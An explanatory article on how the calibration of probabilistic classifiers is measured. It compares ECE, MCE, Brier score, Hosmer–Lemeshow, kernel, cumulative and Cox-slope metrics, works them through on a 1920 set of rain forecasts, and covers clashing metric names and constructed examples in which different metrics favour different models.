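# Can One Number Measure a Model's Calibration? Competing Metrics and the Case for Reporting Several

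## What calibration is and how it became a single number

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and rain falls on about seventy of them, its 70% forecasts are calibrated. If rain falls on only fifty, they are too confident. The same idea applies to machine learning classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes, such as spam and not spam), which usually attach a probability to each answer.

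For an outcome $Y$ that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the definition is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{prediction} = p) = p \quad \text{for every value of } p.$$

Calibration means that the event happens in a share $p$ of the cases that received the prediction $p$. This has to hold separately at 10%, at 70% and at every other value the model uses.

People want this property because they act on probabilities. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard case from decision theory. If the loss from a false alarm is four times the loss from a missed event, the best policy is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. Anyone can calculate this threshold from the two losses if the predictions are calibrated. Otherwise the best threshold may be 0.6 or 0.95, and somebody has to search for it again whenever the losses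 change.

### From single cases to a diagram

A single prediction cannot show that a model is miscalibrated, unless the predicted probability is exactly 0 or 1. When a model gives an event a probability of 0.7, the prediction is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not, and a perfectly calibrated model would make the same errors. Calibration therefore has to be judged over a group of predictions. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions of 0.7, on which a model is perfectly calibrated if seven turn out right. The UK Met Office used to explain its rain forecasts to the public in a similar way, asking readers to think of "a long run of days" with the same stated chance.

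Identical predictions are rare, though. A neural network may give one image a probability of 0.7013 and the next 0.6988, and never repeat either number. So analysts group predictions into bins, each covering a range of probabilities, and compare averages within each bin.

Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a real example, a 1920 table from the *Monthly Weather Review* in which Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. They assume every forecast sat at the centre of its bin, so a forecast in the 20–29% bin counts as 25%. The lowest bin, 0–9%, was empty. The gaps below are calculated from Hallenbeck's counts and that assumption.

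| Forecast chance of rain | Forecasts | Average forecast | Times it rained | Observed frequency | Gap | Forecasts × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 20–29% | 31 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 30–39% | 18 | 0.35 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 40–49% | 15 | 0.45 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 50–59% | 13 | 0.55 | 8 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 60–69% | 15 | 0.65 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
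| 70–79% | 7 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| 80–89% | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 90% and above | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots each row of the table as a point, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. The row for 40–49% becomes the point (0.45, 0.53). If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The points for the twenties and thirties fall just below it, and all the others lie above. From 40% upwards, it rained more often than forecast, by 5 to 15 percentage points, so the forecasts were too cautious.

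A diagram shows where the trouble lies, but it is awkward to compare with twenty other diagrams. It can also mislead the eye: Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, blame the uneven spread of forecasts and the variety of binning procedures. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to its average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of cases in it:

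$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\bigr|$$

Here $B$ is the number of bins, $n_b$ the number of cases in bin $b$, $N$ the total number of cases, $\bar{y}_b$ the observed frequency in the bin and $\bar{p}_b$ the average prediction. The products $n_b \times$ gap in the last column of the table add up to 6.05. Dividing by 123 gives an ECE of 0.049. On average, the stated chance of rain differed from the observed frequency by about five percentage points.

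The formula estimates the true ECE, which is the expected value of $|P(Y=1 \mid p) - p|$ over the whole population of cases and involves no bins. The quality of the estimate depends on the bins. Merging neighbouring rows of Hallenbeck's table into five bins leaves the ECE at 0.049, because the forecasts in each merged pair err in the same direction. Merging further, into one bin below 50% and one above, lowers the ECE to 0.032 even though the forecasts are unchanged. Forecasts in the twenties and thirties were slightly too high and those on either side of them too low, so these errors cancel in the lower bin.

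Narrow bins have the opposite problem. The top two bins in the table each hold only one forecast, so their observed frequency can only be 0 or 1, whatever the forecaster's skill. If the day with the 85% forecast had stayed dry, its bin's gap would have been 0.85 instead of 0.15.

Hallenbeck's bins are equal-width, meaning each covers the same range of probability. The main alternative is equal-mass bins, also called adaptive bins, which each hold the same number of cases. This avoids nearly empty bins but makes bins very wide where predictions are sparse.

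### More than two classes

Rain has two outcomes. An image classifier may choose among a thousand, and then there are at least three things that "calibrated" can mean.

- **Top-label calibration** concerns only the class with the highest probability. Among the cases where that probability is $p$, the model's answer is right in a share $p$ of them.
- **Class-wise calibration** applies the two-outcome definition to each class separately. Among the cases where the model gives class $k$ a probability of $p$, class $k$ is the true one in a share $p$.
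- **Full calibration** concerns the whole list of probabilities at once. Among the cases that received the list (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three classes occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on its top label and still give the wrong probabilities for the other classes. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a vehicle whose classifier distinguishes "no creature", "person" and "animal". To put numbers on this example, suppose the classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) for each of 100 images, of which 90 show no creature and 10 show animals. The top label is perfectly calibrated, since the classifier gave "no creature" a probability of 90% and was right 90 times out of 100. The other two probabilities are wrong, because people were given 10% and never appeared, while animals were given zero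 and appeared in 10 images. An ECE computed on the top label would be 0, but it would be a poor guide for a car that has to brake differently for a pedestrian and a deer.

Class-wise calibration would catch this failure, but there are others that it misses. In another example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a model produces six different outputs equally often. In two of them class 1 has a probability of 0.1. After the output (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) class 1 occurs 20% of the time, and after (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) it never occurs. The average is 10%, as it should be, and the same kind of cancellation happens for every class and for the top label. Only someone who looks at the whole list sees that individual outputs are wrong. (Class-wise calibration does not quite guarantee top-label calibration either. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 predictions in which each class is calibrated, yet the 20 cases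 with a top probability of 0.4 come out right only 35% of the time.)

Full calibration implies both of the weaker kinds, but it is hard to check because an analyst needs many cases with nearly the same list of probabilities, and such cases quickly become scarce as the number of classes grows. According to *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), verification becomes infeasible at four or five classes. The same paper reserves the name "top-label" for a stricter condition, in which the stated confidence has to be right for each predicted class separately, and calls the looser version "confidence calibration". Lane treats the two names as synonyms and describes the looser version as the most common form of calibration.

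### Scores that need no bins

Another tradition scores each forecast separately and averages the scores. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to state anything but what they believed. The Brier score is the squared difference between probability and outcome. Brier's original version sums this over the classes, so it runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. In the paper's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts score 0.19. Someone with no skill who gave 30% every time would score 0.42, and someone who gave 20% every time would score 0.44. By the same formula, someone who always ruled out rain would score 0.60.

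It is no accident that 30% does best among the constant forecasts. If the true probability of an event is $q$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when $f = q$. A score is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If $q$ is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average error of 0.42 by this measure, while a forecast of 1 has an average error of 0.30, so the forecaster scores better by exaggerating. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the class that occurred, is proper, and neural networks commonly train on it. Neither the Brier score nor log loss measures calibration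 alone, because both also reward a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones.

### Recalibration

Brier also sorted 85 forecasts into five bins, compared them with the weather, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. Recalibration is that adjustment done by computer: the developer leaves the trained model as it is and corrects its probabilities afterwards, with the help of labelled cases that the model did not see in training. The best-known method is temperature scaling. A neural network first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number $T$ before the conversion:

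$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the unmodified network ($T = 1$) gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At $T = 2$ the same logits give 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The model is less confident, but the order of the classes is the same, so its answers and accuracy do not change. Developers usually pick the $T$ that minimises log loss on the held-out cases. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the method as still the most popular one for calibrating classifiers, and proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits leaves a model's answers unchanged. It traces the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same single parameter as a test of calibration.

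### History: from rain forecasts to a default metric

Meteorologists worked on calibration long before computer scientists did. Hallenbeck's bins date from 1920 and Brier's score from 1950. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began to issue rain probabilities to the public nationwide. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, no other field had such large sets of closely evaluated forecasts. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew on American programmes of this kind and found that human forecasters could give calibrated probabilities, which meteorologists call "reliable".

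The form of ECE used in machine learning came much later, from three researchers at the University of Pittsburgh. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, defined it for two-outcome problems with ten bins, together with the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap in any bin. Later authors mostly cite their 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which reported ECE alongside MCE, root mean square error, accuracy and a measure of how well the predictions separate the two classes. The paper mainly presented a recalibration method that averages over many bin counts, on the grounds that any single binning may miss the right width, but it still calculated ECE from a single set of ten bins.

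*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made ECE prominent. Guo and colleagues used ECE with 15 equal-width bins as their primary metric and put MCE and log loss in the supplement. They also changed ECE to compare the probability of the top label with accuracy, whereas the Pittsburgh group had compared the probability of the positive class with its frequency. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 categories, LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, had an ECE of 4.85%, while a much more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.26%.

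Temperature scaling did not help everywhere. On a set of Reuters news articles, the ECE rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%, and Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of bins might have affected the measurement. That is a reasonable concern for a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but much less of a concern for a fall from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Other researchers took up both the problem and the metric. In 2019, Vaicenavicius and colleagues listed several papers on better-calibrated classifiers that all relied on reliability diagrams and ECE, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes ECE as the common way to quantify miscalibration. The 2017 result about the networks themselves holds less well for newer models. Lane cites the 2021 paper for the finding that recent models, especially those that do not use convolutions (the standard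 building block of image networks in 2017), are among the best calibrated. Mattei and Loureiro report that language models tend to be fairly well calibrated after their first phase of training, but that later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning put this calibration at risk.

Lane estimates that about ten rival metrics have appeared each year since 2017, and the review counts 82 in all. Guo and colleagues adopted a single statistic because it was convenient, but warned that such a statistic "cannot be comprehensive". ECE averages over bins that someone has to choose, discards the direction of each error, and in its usual form ignores every class except the one with the highest predicted probability. The question is what information a single number loses and whether reporting several recovers it.

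## How 82 metrics differ from one another

Lane's April 2025 survey sorts its 82 metrics into five families, four of them for classifiers. Going by the rows of its summary table, 22 metrics score each prediction separately (point-based), 27 group predictions into bins (bin-based), 23 fit a smooth curve to the outcomes (kernel or curve-based) and 2 keep a running sum of the errors (cumulative). The remaining 8 are for object detectors, programs that find things in an image and draw boxes around them.

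For each metric, the table lists other names, the range of possible values, whether it is a proper scoring rule, whether it comes with a statistical test of perfect calibration, and its pros and cons. Lane finds that no metric is best overall, because each has advantages only under certain conditions. MCE shows the worst case, which matters in safety work, but its value depends heavily on where the bin edges fall. Some metrics rely on random sampling, which Lane considers awkward for assurance work, where two people should get the same number from the same data. The evidence is also limited, because each published comparison covers a small subset of the 82, and which method does best depends on the task. In one comparison that Lane describes, a piecewise linear curve gave the best reliability diagrams, while a different method was best at ranking recalibration methods.

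Hallenbeck's 123 rain forecasts from 1920 are enough to show how the classifier families work. The values below are calculated from the counts in the earlier table, again with every forecast placed at the centre of its bin.

### Scores for single predictions

The Brier score is the best-known point-based metric. In its modern form,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2,$$

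where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ in case $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if that class is the true one and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the number of classes $K$ keeps the score between 0 and 1, whereas Brier's own version ran up to 2, so a two-class score can differ by a factor of two between an old paper and a new one. Neither the Brier score nor log loss needs any tuning. Log loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that then happens, so a single mislabelled case can ruin it.

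Hallenbeck's forecasts have a Brier score of 0.193. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issued the same 123 forecasts would have an expected score of 0.200, which is slightly worse. The gaps between forecast and frequency contribute only 0.003 to the 0.193. The rest arises because a forecast such as 40% misses either way, by 0.6 if the event occurs and by 0.4 if it doesn't.

The Brier score and log loss reach their perfect value only for a classifier that is always certain and always right. Lane writes that this is true of point-based metrics in general, but it is not true of the crudest ones, which compare two averages. The mean bias is the average prediction minus the average outcome. Hallenbeck's average forecast was 0.391 and it rained on 0.423 of the days, so the mean bias is −0.032. It is zero for any forecaster whose errors in opposite directions cancel out, however large they are.

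### Errors from bins

ECE, RMS calibration error and MCE are one formula with different exponents:

$$\text{CE}_r = \left(\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b-\bar{p}_b\bigr|^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

With $r = 1$ this is ECE, and with $r = 2$ it is RMS calibration error. As $r$ grows, the largest gap has more influence on the result, and in the limit the formula gives MCE. Hallenbeck's values for these three metrics are 0.049, 0.058 and 0.15, respectively. The MCE comes from the 80–89% bin, which contains one day.

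All three require choosing the number of bins and a rule for placing their edges. A prediction that moves from 0.699 to 0.701 can cross an edge and make the metric jump. This is one reason researchers who want to train a network directly on a calibration metric choose a different metric or use "soft" bins, in which each prediction belongs partly to several bins.

Binned metrics also count chance variation as error. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, a bin with $n_b$ cases has an expected squared gap of about $\bar{p}_b(1-\bar{p}_b)/n_b$, for the same reason that ten tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly five heads. Over Hallenbeck's nine occupied bins, chance alone would produce an average squared gap of 0.013, compared with the observed 0.003. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with these 123 forecasts would have an ECE of roughly 0.09 on average, well above Hallenbeck's 0.049.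 The data therefore give no good reason to think the forecasts were miscalibrated, even though they looked too cautious in the reliability diagram.

Some metrics correct for this. De-biased versions of the binned error subtract an estimate of the chance part, and for a well-calibrated model the result can be slightly negative, as it would be here. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, popular in medicine, divides by the chance part instead:

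$$\text{HL} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b(\bar{y}_b-\bar{p}_b)^2}{\bar{p}_b(1-\bar{p}_b)}$$

Each bin adds 1 on average under perfect calibration, so nine bins should give about 9. Hallenbeck's forecasts give 2.1. The statistic is designed to test whether miscalibration exists, and it grows with the number of cases, so on a large dataset it can be very high even when a model's probabilities are only slightly off.

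### Errors from a fitted curve

A smooth curve avoids the jumps. To estimate how often the event happens at a prediction of 0.70, a kernel method takes a weighted average of all the outcomes, with the most weight on cases whose predictions lie near 0.70:

$$\hat{y}(p) = \frac{\sum_i k\!\left(\frac{p-p_i}{h}\right)y_i}{\sum_i k\!\left(\frac{p-p_i}{h}\right)}$$

The kernel $k$ is usually a bell curve, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. The average distance between the curve and the predictions, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i|\hat{y}(p_i)-p_i|$, then replaces ECE. The integrated calibration index (ICI), from medical statistics, is this average for a curve fitted by local regression. In the version Lane describes, the regression fits a parabola around each point to the nearest 75% of the data.

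Metrics that replace bins with a kernel or a fitted curve still depend on tuning. A wide kernel blurs real differences, as wide bins do, and a narrow one follows the noise. Two of the kernel metrics in the survey fix the bandwidth, one at 0.08 and the other at 0.01. The documentation of calzone, a software package for measuring calibration, lists dependence on the curve and its fitting parameters as the drawback of ICI, and dependence on binning as the drawback of ECE.

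Smooth ECE (smECE) sets its own bandwidth. It smooths the errors $y_i - p_i$ where the methods above smooth the outcomes:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-p_i)\,K_\sigma(t,p_i)\right|dt$$

A wider kernel $K_\sigma$ lets more errors of opposite sign cancel, so $\text{smECE}_\sigma$ falls as the width $\sigma$ rises. A search finds the width at which $\text{smECE}_\sigma = \sigma$, and that value is the metric. The user has nothing to set, but the design still involves choices, such as using a bell curve reflected at 0 and 1 to keep all the weight within the range of possible probabilities.

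A much older method fits a curve with only two parameters. Cox's intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log odds of the predictions:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid p)}{P(Y=0\mid p)} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Perfect calibration means $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If $b$ is 1, a positive intercept means the event happens more often than predicted. Lane interprets the intercept the opposite way, which does not fit the equation. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. For two classes, temperature scaling applies the same slope, with $b = 1/T$.

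Hallenbeck's forecasts give $a \approx 0.26$ and $b \approx 1.2$. According to this fit, a forecast of 50% corresponded to a 56% chance of rain, and forecasts near 0% or 100% should have been even closer to those values. Both standard errors are about 0.25, so neither estimate is clearly different from its ideal value.

The intercept and slope need no tuning, and they show the direction of the error, which ECE does not. Lane considers having two numbers a disadvantage for anyone who wants to compare many recalibration methods automatically. A more serious limitation, which calzone's documentation also mentions, is that the fit misses some kinds of miscalibration. If the true curve weaves back and forth across the diagonal, the best two-parameter fit can have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1, the values for perfect calibration.

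### Errors from a running sum

The cumulative metrics use neither bins nor curves. The analyst sorts the cases by prediction and adds up outcome minus prediction along the way:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i-p_i), \qquad \text{KS} = \max_{k}|C_k|, \qquad \text{Kuiper} = \max_k C_k - \min_k C_k$$

The Kuiper formula includes the starting point $C_0 = 0$. The cumulative sum rises over ranges where predictions are too low and falls over ranges where they are too high. For a calibrated model, it only fluctuates around zero.

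Forecasts with the same stated probability have no natural order, so for Hallenbeck it makes sense to look at the sum only after the last forecast at each stated probability. Before division by 123, the sums at those points are 0.70, −0.05, −0.35, 0.90, 1.75, 3.00, 3.75, 3.90 and 3.95 days. The largest absolute value is 3.95, which gives a KS calibration error of 0.032. The range from −0.35 to 3.95 gives a Kuiper statistic of 0.035. The Kuiper statistic is the largest net error over any unbroken stretch of predictions. Here that stretch is 40% and above, where it rained on 4.3 more days than the forecasts implied.

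*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) argues for these statistics mainly because they have no tuning parameters. An analyst who can choose the bins can "fudge results (whether purposefully or unintentionally)", which is a particular concern when a regulator wants one standard for everyone. Both statistics also have known large-sample distributions under perfect calibration, so a significance test needs no simulation.

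A drawback of KS is that errors in opposite directions cancel in its running sum. Suppose a model's predictions are alternately ten points too high and ten points too low, at 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and so on, with equally many cases at each value. The true ECE is 0.10, but each step cancels the error from the one before, so KS stays close to zero. Hallenbeck's KS value happens to equal the size of the mean bias, because the running sum peaks at the end, where it is the total error.

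### Object detectors

Detectors need their own metrics because "correct" is harder to define for them. A predicted box rarely matches the true one exactly, so the analyst has to decide how much overlap is enough, often half the total area the two boxes cover. Objects the detector misses also have no confidence score.

Several of the eight metrics modify ECE to address one of these problems. Detection ECE can bin the boxes by confidence, horizontal and vertical position, width and height. Five bins for each of these five properties make $5^5 = 3125$ bins, so the calculation leaves out any bin with fewer than eight boxes, which discards a good part of the data. Localisation-aware ECE compares the confidence with the share of correct boxes multiplied by their average overlap. Expected global calibration error treats every missed object as a false detection made with full confidence.

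### Thirty-two metrics from one formula

Much of the variety among bin-based metrics comes from a few choices that can be made independently. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) puts five of these choices, each with two options, into one formula called general calibration error.

| Decision | Setting in ECE | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bin | Equal-width | Equal-mass |
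| Probabilities that count | Top label only | All classes |
| Treatment of classes | Pooled | Separate, then averaged |
| Threshold | None | Leave out probabilities below 0.01 |
| Norm | Absolute gaps | Squared gaps, then the root |

Five switches give $2^5 = 32$ metrics. Changing ECE to count all classes, and to treat them separately, gives static calibration error (SCE):

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{\text{ECE}_1+\text{ECE}_2+\dots+\text{ECE}_K}{K}$$

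Here $\text{ECE}_k$ is the binned error between the predicted probabilities for class $k$ and how often class $k$ occurs. SCE with equal-mass bins is adaptive calibration error (ACE), which weights every bin equally. Adding a threshold gives thresholded ACE. An RMS calibration error that predates the paper differs from ECE in the first and last switches.

Nixon and colleagues switch away from equal-width bins because modern networks give most of their answers with very high confidence, so one or two bins usually determine nearly the whole ECE. They count all classes because some users, such as doctors, may care about the second or third most likely disease as much as the first.

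Pooling hides errors that differ between classes. Suppose a model predicts "cat" and "dog" equally often at 70% confidence, and 60% of the cat predictions and 80% of the dog predictions are correct. The pooled gap between confidence and accuracy is zero at that confidence level, but each class has a gap of ten points.

The threshold keeps tiny probabilities from dominating the average when there are many classes. Imagine a classifier for a thousand classes that always gives one class a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.0001. Suppose its top answer is right only 60% of the time, and that top answers and mistakes are spread evenly over the classes. Its top-label ECE is 0.30, which is very poor, but its SCE is only about 0.0006, because 999 of every thousand probabilities are tiny and so are their gaps. Leaving out the tiny probabilities solves this, but the metric then no longer measures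 calibration on rare events. Nixon and colleagues point out that the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 may be what matters if the event is an accident or a rare disease.

With fewer than a hundred classes, only 24 of the 32 metrics are distinct. The top probability then always exceeds 0.01, so the threshold has no effect on the sixteen metrics that count only the top label, and eight of them duplicate the other eight. Counting the number of bins as a sixth decision would add many more metrics, because it has far more than two settings. Nixon and colleagues report that the 32 versions rank the same recalibration methods very differently.

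### Different targets and different estimates

Two metrics can differ on a dataset for two reasons. If they estimate the same quantity, they would converge to the same number with unlimited data, so the difference between them on a real dataset is estimation error. If they measure different quantities, they would still differ no matter how much data we had. The table applies this distinction to Hallenbeck's forecasts.

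| Metric | Value | Target quantity | Tuning choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.049 | Average absolute gap (true ECE) | Bins |
| Average gap to the Cox curve | 0.037 | Average absolute gap, if the curve has the right shape | Type of curve |
| RMS calibration error | 0.058 | Root of the average squared gap | Bins |
| MCE | 0.15 | Largest gap | Bins |
| Mean bias | −0.032 | Average prediction minus event frequency | None |
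| KS calibration error | 0.032 | Largest absolute running sum | None |
| Kuiper statistic | 0.035 | Largest net error over any stretch | None |
| Cox intercept and slope | 0.26 and 1.2 | Best straight line in log odds | None |
| Brier score | 0.193 | Expected squared error, including what calibration cannot remove | None |

The top two rows both estimate the true ECE, one as 0.049 and the other as 0.037, and 123 forecasts are too few to tell which is closer. ICI, de-biased ECE and equal-mass ECE also estimate this quantity. The remaining rows measure other quantities. RMS calibration error is never smaller than ECE on the same bins, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. The difference between 0.049 and 0.058 therefore shows how unequal the gaps are and doesn't mean that either number is wrong.

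Binned metrics do not fit this division perfectly. With fixed bins, ECE converges to a value at or below the true ECE as the data grow, because errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel. It converges to the true value only if the bins also narrow, slowly enough that the number of predictions in each keeps growing. A 15-bin ECE and a 20-bin ECE are therefore best treated as two imperfect estimates of one quantity. Reporting ECE at several bin counts shows how much the estimate depends on the bins, but not the direction of the errors, the worst case or calibration on the classes that ECE ignores.

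Nixon and colleagues' 32 metrics come from five two-way choices. Four of these change the quantity being estimated, while the fifth, the type of bin, changes only how it is estimated. The metrics therefore cover sixteen quantities, with two estimators for each. This limits what comparing the metrics can show. Nixon and colleagues note that ECE and SCE estimate different values, so even a simulation with a known truth cannot show which is more accurate.

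For the same reason, 82 metrics do not mean 82 targets. The survey's bin-based family includes a signed version of ECE, which leaves out the absolute value:

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,(\bar{y}_b-\bar{p}_b) = \bar{y}-\bar{p}$$

The signed ECE is the mean bias with the opposite sign, whatever the bins. Multiplying each bin's average by its number of cases gives back the bin's total, so the bins drop out of the formula and only the two overall averages remain. For two classes, "global squared bias" is the square of the signed ECE, and the "multi-class difference of confidence and accuracy" is its absolute value. Lane's table therefore has three entries for the same information. Lane points out other duplicates, such as the proper linear score, which for two classes is equivalent to the Brier score.

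### Names that collide

With so many metrics, the abbreviations have run out. Lane's survey alone contains most of the clashes below.

| Label | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Adaptive calibration error: equal-mass bins, each class separately | Average calibration error: for object detectors, equal-width bins that all have the same weight |
| SCE | Static calibration error: equal-width bins, each class separately | Smooth calibration error: no bins, errors weighted by the least favourable slowly changing function of the prediction |
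| MCE | Maximum calibration error: the largest gap | Marginal error: binned error for each class, then a weighted sum |
| ICE | Imbalanced calibration error: extra weight for small bins | Interval calibration error: an average over many bin widths and positions |
| TCE | Top-label error | Test-based calibration error: the share of predictions that a statistical test rejects |
| Smooth ECE | Smooths the outcomes with a fixed bandwidth of 0.01 | Smooths the errors and sets its own bandwidth (smECE) |
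| SMECE | Soft mean ECE | Lane's spelling of smECE |

The last clash is the most recent, and the two metrics have little in common. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, deals with data in which the label is itself a probability, for example a radiologist's statement that a scan is 70% likely to show cancer. The formula is that of ECE with one change, in which $\bar{y}^*_b$, the average of these probabilistic labels in a bin, replaces the observed frequency:

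$$\text{SMECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_b-\bar{y}^*_b\bigr|$$

SMECE uses ordinary bins, so it is not smooth, and it measures agreement with the labeller. Suppose a radiologist gives each scan in a set a 70% chance of being malignant, but only half turn out to be. A model that copies the radiologist has an SMECE of 0 on these scans and an ECE of 0.20. Leznik regards SMECE as the correct metric whenever labels are probabilities, and reports a simulation in which a model that reproduces the labels exactly still has an ECE of 0.115, however large the sample. That simulation rounds each label to 0 or 1 before calculating ECE. Leznik acknowledges that if the outcomes occurred with the stated probabilities, the ECE would go to zero as the sample grew. The choice between the two metrics depends on whether the user trusts the labeller or wants to check predictions against actual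 outcomes.

Readers can resolve most of these clashes by looking up the full name, but it is harder to notice when the same full name stands for different calculations. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) compares the definition of static calibration error in Nixon and colleagues' paper with the widely used code for it. The definition treats each class separately and then averages, whereas the code pools the classes within each bin. In the example of the cats and dogs, the predictions at 70% would add to the error under the definition but not under the code. A later study that reports "SCE" and cites Nixon and colleagues may have used either calculation.

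"Top-label ECE" has a similar problem. It normally means one calculation over all top predictions together, but MAPIE, another software library, calculates the error for each label separately and averages the results, according to its *Theoretical Description*. Plain ECE also has more than one definition. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues define a version that weights each bin by its width rather than its number of cases. The sparse bins at the top of Hallenbeck's table, which have large gaps, then count as much as the full ones, and the ECE of the same 123 forecasts rises from 0.049 to about 0.06.

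## Constructed examples and simulations where the truth is known

With real data, nobody knows a model's true calibration, so when two metrics disagree it is hard to tell whether one of them is wrong. Researchers therefore construct data, choosing both the predictions and the true frequency of the event behind each prediction, so that they can compare every metric with the true calibration.

### Three models and three winners

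Suppose three models predict a yes-or-no outcome for the same 1,000 cases, 420 of which turn out positive. Each model uses only two different probabilities.

| Model | Prediction | Cases | Positive | Observed frequency | Prediction minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 500 | 125 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| A | 0.64 | 500 | 295 | 0.59 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 900 | 360 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
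| C | 0.22 | 500 | 150 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.62 | 500 | 270 | 0.54 | +0.08 |

We assume the observed frequencies are the true ones, so none of the differences below is due to chance. A million cases in the same proportions would give exactly the same values.

| Metric | A | B | C | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | B |
| RMS calibration error | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.08 | A |
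| MCE | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.08 | A |
| Absolute mean bias | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | C |
| KS calibration error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | B |

Model B has the lowest ECE because it is exactly right for 900 cases, and its error of 0.30 on the other 100 adds only 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 to the average. Squaring gives that error much more weight, so B's RMS error is √(0.1 × 0.30²) = 0.095, the worst of the three. A's stays at 0.05 because A is wrong by the same amount everywhere. Model C has the largest typical error, but its predictions are 0.08 too low on half the cases and 0.08 too high on the rest, so the errors cancel and its average prediction is exactly 0.42.

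Each of these conclusions is right for some users. An insurer that charges each customer the predicted probability times the sum insured would misprice its policies least, on average, with B. A hospital that only needs to know how many of 1,000 patients will need a bed should use C, which predicts 420, whereas B predicts 450 and A predicts 470.

B would be a bad choice for anyone who acts only on high probabilities. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed event, the threshold is again 0.8, and only B's predictions exceed it. B's user raises 100 alarms, of which 40 are false, for a loss of 160 units. Raising no alarms in those 100 cases would have meant a loss of 60. Users of A and C raise no alarms, which is the best policy because the event is at most 60% likely in every group.

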